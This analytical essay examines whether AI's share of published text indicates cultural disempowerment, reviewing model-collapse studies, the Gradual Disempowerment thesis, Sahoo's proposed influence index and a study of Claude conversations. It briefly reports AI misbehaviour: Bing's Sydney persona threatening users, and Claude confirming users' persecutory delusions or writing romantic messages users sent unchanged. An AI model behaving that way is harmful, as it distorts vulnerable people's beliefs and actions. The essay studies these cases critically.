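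Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, replied that this setup throws away the old data at every step, whereas real developers add new data to what they have. They trained sequences of small language models both ways. The error grew with each generation when synthetic text replaced the earlier data, but stayed level or fell when synthetic text was added to it.

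They also proved a version of the result for simple linear models. If each generation's data replace the last, every generation adds about the same amount of error, and the total grows without limit. If data accumulate, the errors of generation *i* are diluted by all the data collected before it, so that generation adds an amount proportional to 1/*i*². The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … stays below 1.65, so the total error is also bounded.

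The experiments have limits. The largest language model had 125 million parameters, which is very small by current standards, and the "real" stories it was first trained on were written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In a test on pictures of faces, error rose slowly even when data accumulated, and details such as glasses disappeared.

Later studies disagree about how well human data protects against model collapse. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) cites research showing that regularly adding new human data prevents collapse, while *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites a finding by Dohmatob and colleagues that collapse persists even when real and synthetic data are mixed. Part of the dispute is about definitions. Gerstgrasser and colleagues count collapse as avoided if the error stops growing, but *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) points out that a model trained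 on accumulated synthetic data can still end up worse than one trained on real data alone.

All of these remedies depend on a supply of human language that models have not influenced. Yakura and colleagues argue that their podcast results call this supply into question, because even unscripted speech now reflects some of ChatGPT's word choices. They are right in principle, but the effect they measured is small. A few dozen words became more common, and one of the most conspicuous has since fallen below its old level. Text from before 2022 is free of this influence, but that supply is fixed and covers nothing that has happened since.

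## Whether the share indicates cultural disempowerment

The podcast study and the writing experiments found AI influence that counting AI text would not detect. The count could still work as a warning sign if it tends to rise as people lose influence over culture. Whether it does depends on what losing influence means, and on several steps between a page being flagged as AI-generated and that loss.

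### The claim about culture

The claim comes from *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), which also has a shorter, peer-reviewed version, *Position*. The paper describes culture as something that evolves. Beliefs, habits, stories and works compete for attention, and some spread while others die out. Nobody steers the whole process, yet the results have mostly suited people well enough, which Kulveit and colleagues attribute to human participation. Until now an idea could survive only if people thought of it, liked it enough to repeat it and taught it to others. An idea that badly harmed its followers tended to lose them. For example, a sect that forbids its members to have children has to keep recruiting outsiders, and most such sects disappear.

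*Memetic Capture* (Sahoo, 2026) describes culture's dependence on human hosts as a weak but real guardrail. That dependence did not prevent foot-binding from lasting in China for most of a thousand years.

Culture still depended on people after earlier technologies arrived. The printing press changed which works spread, but people still wrote and read them. AI can write a story, recommend it, discuss it with the reader and pass it on as training text to the next model, so ideas could spread with little human involvement at any stage. The argument does not assume that AI systems are designed to cause this or aim for it. Companies and audiences adopt them because they are cheap and always available, and human influence declines as a by-product.

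*Gradual Disempowerment* distinguishes relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people's share of influence falls, though their lives may be as good as before or better. In absolute disempowerment, people are worse off by their own standards, for instance because the culture around them no longer meets their needs and they can't change it.

If the claim of cultural disempowerment is right, people would make a falling share of widely consumed works and spend more of their social time with AI, and culture would change faster. Most of this would also happen, at least in the early years, if people were simply adopting a useful tool. The claim also depends on AI continuing to improve. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, identifies uninterrupted technological progress as an assumption they share. If progress stalled while AI text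 was cheap to produce but little read, the AI-generated share could stay high for decades with no further loss of human influence.

### The argument from the share

Getting from a high AI-generated share to a loss of human influence takes five premises:

1. The measured share tracks the true share.
2. An item counted as AI-generated had less human direction.
3. What people publish reaches an audience.
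4. What reaches an audience shapes culture.
5. When AI text shapes culture, people lose influence and have not merely changed tools.

Kulveit and colleagues do not base their case on this argument. One of the several measures they propose is limited to widely consumed content. But readers alarmed by a headline such as "half of new articles are AI" rely on something like these five steps.

**The measured share may not track the true share.** Two estimates for English web pages in the summer of 2026 are 10% and 33%, though both teams used the same detector. Measurement errors may also be changing over time, for instance if people are picking up a model's style.

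For a warning sign, the direction of change matters more than the level, and the evidence on direction is better. Detectors, vocabulary counts and the labelled accounts on X have different sources of error, yet all show strong growth, so AI use has clearly grown. They don't establish whether growth has recently sped up or stopped, which matters more to anyone watching for a turning point.

**Items counted as AI-generated did not necessarily have less human direction.** About two-thirds of writing requests to ChatGPT concern text that the user supplied, and a machine translation can keep all of the original author's ideas. Before ChatGPT, people also wrote a great many web pages to a formula, for search engines, on subjects they knew nothing about. Replacing those writers with a model removes little human judgement.

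The premise only has to hold on average, and it probably does. Newspapers, for example, often seem to publish AI drafts without checking them. People who ask AI for a text also may not direct what it says. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study of conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude, found people who had sent messages Claude drafted for them and later said things like "it wasn't me".

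The AI-generated share of published work is weaker evidence of cultural disempowerment when that work has little or no audience, as with most AI music. Measuring the share of what people read or hear mostly solves this problem. Text without readers may still matter because it enters the training data of models whose output people do read, but this effect is slower and less certain, and developers filter what they train on.

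Work that reaches an audience shapes culture, but the size of the audience doesn't measure its influence. Pangram flagged AI use in more than a quarter of American newspapers' weather reports, and a million people could read one of those reports without changing their minds about anything, while a novel with 5,000 readers could matter more.

The reply draws on the experiments with chatbots and writing assistants, in which AI text changed people's words and opinions without their noticing. But the experiments also weaken the reply, because some of those people used none of the AI's wording. The share misses that influence, and it also counts a lot of text that influences no one.

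Sahoo describes another influence that the share would miss. In February 2023, users of Microsoft's Bing chatbot drew out a persona called Sydney, which declared its love for some people and threatened others. Transcripts spread through news reports and social media within weeks, and researchers later found that models from other companies would readily imitate Sydney. Sahoo attributes this to the training loop and says that humans did not propagate the pattern. But humans played a large part, since users provoked the persona and journalists and readers spread it. Either way, a few transcripts reached millions of people and several models without visibly affecting the AI-generated share.

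The last premise, that people lose influence rather than just change tools, is the most disputed. Whether it holds depends on what kind of thing a language model is.

### Large models as a cultural technology

*Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) compares language models to writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, which let people use information that others have gathered, and rejects the view that the models are intelligent agents. A market price condenses what thousands of buyers and sellers know into one number, losing most of the detail. A language model does something similar with text. On this view, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a cover letter is dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier applicants whose letters were in the training data, and with the workers who rated the model's answers.

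If they are right, a page written by a model is still a product of human culture. Counting it as a loss to that culture would be like counting every printed book as a loss because a press produced it. In *AI as Social Technology*, a later paper that builds on this work, Farrell and Shalizi call it a category error to see large models as self-motivated agents in the making.

Farrell and colleagues' view fits best when a person asks for something and uses the answer. It fits less well on X, where programs pick out misleading posts and write notes about them without being asked for each one. Farrell and colleagues allowed that agent-like systems might one day exist, but in March 2025 they thought existing systems were very far from human abilities to learn about the world and form new goals. AI systems have since taken on more work without step-by-step instruction, so agent-like systems need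 more attention than they gave them.

The disagreement is also smaller than it looks, because Kulveit and colleagues' argument doesn't depend on AI being an agent. Markets and bureaucracies are not agents, and Farrell and colleagues give examples of both going wrong. Central banks reduced the economy to a few variables and paid little attention to the housing market before the crash of 2008. Market prices leave out the damage from carbon emissions. Such systems can produce results that few people want and nobody intended, and a culture run largely by language models could do the same.

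The two sides mainly disagree about whether people would be able to correct cultural disempowerment. Farrell and colleagues point out that new institutions followed earlier technologies, such as editors, peer review and libel law after print, and deposit insurance after banking. They stress that people had to fight for these institutions. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that people could win those fights because the systems needed them as workers, customers, soldiers and voters, and that AI could remove that need. The disagreement therefore depends on whether people keep that leverage, and an AI-generated share gives no information about this.

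The share also can't show who gains the influence that people lose. Farrell and colleagues worry that centralised ownership of large models could let a few companies keep most of the benefits at the expense of those who produce the information. Suppose models write half of a country's text. If nearly everyone uses one company's model, that company's choices about tone and subject matter affect half of what people read. If 1,000 towns and universities each train their own, no single owner has much power. The share is 50% in both cases, but in the first, influence has passed from many people to a few, so it would be misleading to say it had passed from people to machines.

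They also take seriously the fear that models make culture more uniform. A model is most accurate about what was common in its training data and least accurate about what was rare, so its output tends towards the average. They think designers could counter this, for example by having models with different perspectives debate one another. They do not predict small or harmless effects, and they say that thinking of models as cultural technologies makes their potential impact look larger, since earlier ones such as print and markets transformed whole societies.

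The argument's last premise therefore holds only under some conditions. A model that supplies the words is closer to a tool if a person decides what to say and what to pass on, but the comparison with print fails if nobody does, because people have always chosen which books to print.

### Two imagined societies

Two hypothetical societies show how poor an indicator of cultural disempowerment the AI-generated share can be. In the *dictating society*, people tell a model what they want to say and correct its draft. Editors, teachers and friends decide what to pass on, and people talk mostly to one another. In the *curated society*, people write nearly everything themselves, but AI systems choose what each person sees, and most people's main conversation partner is an AI companion.

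| | Dictating society | Curated society |
|---|---|---|
| Text worded by a model | 90% | 5% |
| Who decides what a text says | People | Mostly people |
| Who chooses what spreads | People | AI systems |
| Main conversation partners | People | AI companions |

People in the dictating society still think of ideas, judge them and teach them, and Kulveit and colleagues think these activities have kept culture tied to human interests. People in the curated society supply the raw material but have little say in what becomes of it. Yet judged by the AI-generated share, the dictating society is 18 times worse off. Weighting each text by attention would not help, because people could spend 90% of their reading time on model-worded text in the dictating society and 5% in the curated society.

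Selection alone can change a culture quickly. Suppose musicians in the curated society write equal numbers of sad and cheerful songs, and the recommendation system gives each cheerful song three times the audience of each sad one. Each year, musicians write in proportion to what they heard the year before. Cheerful songs rise from 50% of new music to 75% after one year, 90% after two and 96% after three. Nobody chose this shift, and the AI-generated share of songs stays at zero.

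The dictating society might not last. Dictating takes effort, and people in a hurry might stop reading the drafts, then stop giving detailed instructions. Sharma and colleagues give the example of someone who cares about a forest and, short of time, asks an AI to write a public comment about a plan to clear it. The comment may not say what she thinks. If 5% of the model-worded texts in the dictating society misstated their authors' views in this way, 4.5% of everything written there would express a view its author did not hold. The dictating society is assumed to check its drafts, but people in a real society with a 90% share might not. So a high share could be an early sign of trouble even where the share itself does no harm.

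The share would also be a decent indicator in practice if AI's part in all three roles usually grew together. Societies where AI writes most text may also tend to be those where it does most of the choosing and talking, since the same falling costs drive all three, but nobody has measured this across countries. Within a single medium, AI often fills one role while people fill another. AI accounts wrote half of the visible Community Notes on X in May 2026, but human volunteers rated which notes X would show. On many video platforms, people made most of the clips and an algorithm orders them. Sahoo treats the recommendation algorithms of the 2010s as the nearest precedent for cultural disempowerment, and says they shifted elections and radicalised politics. Researchers still dispute how large those effects were, but if he is even partly right, the damage came when the AI-generated share was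 close to zero.

### Sahoo's index of human influence

Sahoo proposes an index that would cover choosing and talking as well as making. His Cultural Human Influence Index has four parts, each between 0 and 1, with 1 meaning full human influence:

- *Production* is 1 minus the AI-generated share of attention, averaged over domains such as music or news with a weight for each.
- *Selection* is the proportion of decisions about what to distribute that people make with meaningful oversight, weighted by the reach of each channel.
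- *Participation* is the time people spend socially with other people, divided by all their social time with people and AI.
- *Diversity* is the variety of AI-generated culture divided by the variety of human culture in the same country, up to a maximum of 1.

The index is a weighted sum of the four scores. Applying it to the two societies requires inventing some values. Both societies have the same diversity score to keep the comparison simple.

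| Part | Dictating society | Curated society |
|---|---|---|
| Production | 0.10 | 0.95 |
| Selection | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| Participation | 0.95 | 0.30 |
| Diversity | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Index with equal weights | 0.69 | 0.53 |

Unlike the share, the index ranks the societies correctly when its weights are equal. Sahoo sets no weights, however, and would leave them to citizen assemblies in each country, because experts who fixed them would impose one culture's priorities on everyone. If an assembly gave production more than 37% of the weight and split the rest equally, the curated society would score higher. Scores would not be comparable between countries with different weights, and a government could improve its score by changing the weights.

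Sahoo defines the production part as the proportion of widely consumed works "primarily created by humans", but his formula uses the AI-generated share of attention. The two differ whenever a person directs a model. For the dictating society, the formula gives 0.10, while the definition could give a value near 1. If the index used 1, the dictating society would score higher than the other society under any weights, except that the two would tie if all the weight were on diversity.

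For selection, oversight counts as meaningful if a person has the authority to overrule the algorithm and does so more often than some minimum rate. Suppose a video platform has four times the reach of a newspaper. If people with real oversight make 2% of the platform's choices and all of the newspaper's, the score is (4 × 0.02 + 1 × 1) / 5, or about 0.22. The minimum rate is meant to stop companies from appointing someone to approve everything. It would also penalise an editor who seldom needs to overrule an algorithm that has learned her taste well. It's unclear how the formula would treat friends who send each other links, though much of culture spreads that way.

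How AI use affects participation depends on what the AI time replaced. If someone who spends an hour a day with friends starts spending another hour with a chatbot, her ratio falls from 1 to 0.5, whether the chatbot replaced a second hour with friends or an hour of television. *Gradual Disempowerment* asks how to tell AI that adds to human cultural activity from AI that displaces it, and a ratio can't distinguish the two without a record of what people did before.

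The diversity part uses Shannon entropy, which is high when works are spread evenly over many categories and low when most fall into one. Suppose human culture is spread evenly over four traditions, which gives 2 bits. If AI puts 70% of its output into one tradition and 10% into each of the others, its entropy is about 1.36 bits and the score is 1.36/2 = 0.68. If people read this output and start to write in the same proportions, human entropy also falls to 1.36 bits and the score rises to a perfect 1. Sahoo notes that the human baseline could shrink and says assemblies would have to recalibrate. He doesn't mention that entropy ignores which categories are large. In a region where people write 70% in Welsh and 30% in English, a model that wrote 30% in Welsh and 70% in English would also score 1.

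Sahoo does not calculate the index for any country, and most of the data do not exist. Measuring production requires attention figures that streaming services and booksellers keep private. Measuring participation requires surveys and logs from people's own devices, which raises privacy problems. He proves some formal results, for example that harmful cultural change could not spread undetected for longer than the index's review period. But the proof assumes that the index measures such change accurately, which is in doubt, and he describes these results as analytical, not empirical.

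Sahoo's strongest argument for having an index at all is that people can't be relied on to notice cultural disempowerment. Someone who loses a job knows it, but culture shapes what people want, so a person whose tastes have drifted may be content with the result. This makes satisfaction surveys a poor test. It also makes the claim hard to refute, since evidence that people are happy wouldn't count against it. Every culture forms the tastes by which its members judge it, and most members would not call that disempowerment. Sahoo also accepts that a community could knowingly choose more AI culture and lower its own score, and he sees no clean way to resolve this.

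### Dashboards and decisions

Joep Storm's website *Tracking AI Influence* collects indicators of AI's role in the economy, culture and society alongside recent news, so that readers can follow several trends at once. This avoids the problem of choosing weights for the indicators, but readers have to work out what a change in one means for the others.

The site describes gradual disempowerment as a world in which AI becomes indispensable while human participation and influence decline. These are separate trends, and figures for the first are much easier to find. AI's role can grow quickly while human activity falls much less, as happened with Community Notes on X. A dashboard would be more informative if it showed counts of human activity next to each AI percentage.

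*I started with a workplace question*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests tracking decisions instead of content, using indicators of how often AI shapes consequential decisions and how much influence people retain over them. The worry is that people will stay formally accountable while losing real control. For culture, the relevant decisions might be which books a publisher accepts or which stories lead a news site. An outsider can run a detector on the published stories, but finding out who chose them requires access to the newsroom.

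### Disempowerment in conversations with a chatbot

Sharma and colleagues, from Anthropic, the University of Toronto and the ACS Research Group, looked for signs of lost influence in people's conversations with an AI. Two of them, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*. The team calls a person *situationally disempowered* to the extent that she holds false beliefs about reality, makes value judgements that aren't really her own, or acts against her values. Losing a skill doesn't count by itself, since someone who relies on GPS and can no longer navigate by the stars is no less able to go where she wants.

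A transcript rarely shows a person's values, so the team rated each conversation's potential for disempowerment, from none to severe. One AI model screened 1.5 million Claude conversations from a week in December 2025 and removed irrelevant ones, such as purely technical work. A stronger model then rated the rest.

| Measure | Rate |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs | 0.076% of conversations |
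| Severe potential to distort value judgements or actions | Between 0.01% and 0.1% for each |
| Moderate or severe potential of any kind, relationships and lifestyle | About 8% |
| The same, society and culture | About 5% |
| The same, software development | Under 1% |
| Signs that beliefs had in fact been distorted | 0.048% of conversations |
| Signs that actions had in fact been distorted | 0.018% of conversations |

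In some severe cases, Claude confirmed people's beliefs that spies or relatives were persecuting them. In others, it wrote dozens of romantic messages that users seem to have sent unchanged. Such cases are rare, but at a rate of 0.076%, 100 million conversations a day would include about 76,000 of them. If they were spread randomly, someone with 1,000 conversations would have about an even chance of at least one. They are probably concentrated among a small number of vulnerable users, so far fewer people would be affected, but each of them more often.

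The ratings are less certain than the sample size suggests. The team reports that over 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human rater's. This is a lenient test on a four-level scale, because a model that always answered "mild" would be within one level on every conversation that people had not rated severe. The screening step also missed about a tenth of the conversations with moderate or severe signs. The team acknowledges that its figures for distortion that actually happened are probably too low, since people who regret following a chatbot's advice may not go back and tell it.

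The share of conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential also appeared to rise between late 2024 and late 2025, particularly after May 2025. That trend comes from conversations on which users chose to give feedback, so a change in who gives feedback could have produced it. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential. This gives some support to Sahoo's point that people may not experience the loss as a loss, although they may also just like handing over decisions.

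This method covers romantic messages that a count of published text would mostly miss, since few would ever appear on the web, and it can record that their senders regretted them, which a detector can't. But it measures something narrower than cultural disempowerment. By the team's definition, a person with accurate beliefs who acts on her own values is not situationally disempowered, even if the world around her ignores those values. Everyone in a country could meet that standard in every conversation while AI systems decided which books, songs and arguments they heard about. Sharma and colleagues describe the scenario of Kulveit and colleagues as more structural and more permanent than situational disempowerment.

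Human-directed AI use could still lead to cultural disempowerment. People will probably have to compete with other people who use AI before they have to compete with AI systems acting alone. If those human-AI teams work faster and more cheaply, their work could crowd out the rest even if it reflects nobody's values very well. A society in which people dictate and AI writes would then be less healthy than it looks, and the problem would show up in the instructions people give and how they treat the drafts.

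### What the share can add

The share is most useful as an input to the production part of an index like Sahoo's, if it measures what people consume. Existing figures cover music and books reasonably well. AI tracks get under 0.5% of plays on Apple Music, and AI books got about 3% of the ratings in Reimers and Waldfogel's sample of Amazon ebooks. Weighting the two equally gives a production score of about 0.98. This overstates human influence, since it leaves out undisclosed AI use by established musicians, and ratings are only a proxy for reading time. Even so, AI's share of consumption is far below its share of new releases, which is above a third for the music and above 60% for the ebooks.

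Comparing AI's share of what is published with its share of what people consume also provides some information about selection. If the gap between the two on Apple Music closed for songs of the same age, either listeners had stopped preferring human music or the service had started to promote AI tracks. These explanations have opposite implications for human influence. Outsiders could see that something had changed, but only the service's own records could show which explanation was right.

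Finally, researchers measuring the share can study the flagged texts more closely and ask how they were written, much as NeurIPS asked some authors for earlier versions of their papers. Suppose half of a country's new articles are AI-generated, and a follow-up of 200 of the AI-generated ones finds that a person worked out the argument and checked the draft in 140. About 15% of all new articles would then lack much human direction. If a second survey a few years later found that the AI-generated share was still 50%, but that a person had done both in only 60 of 200, the 15% would have risen to 35%.
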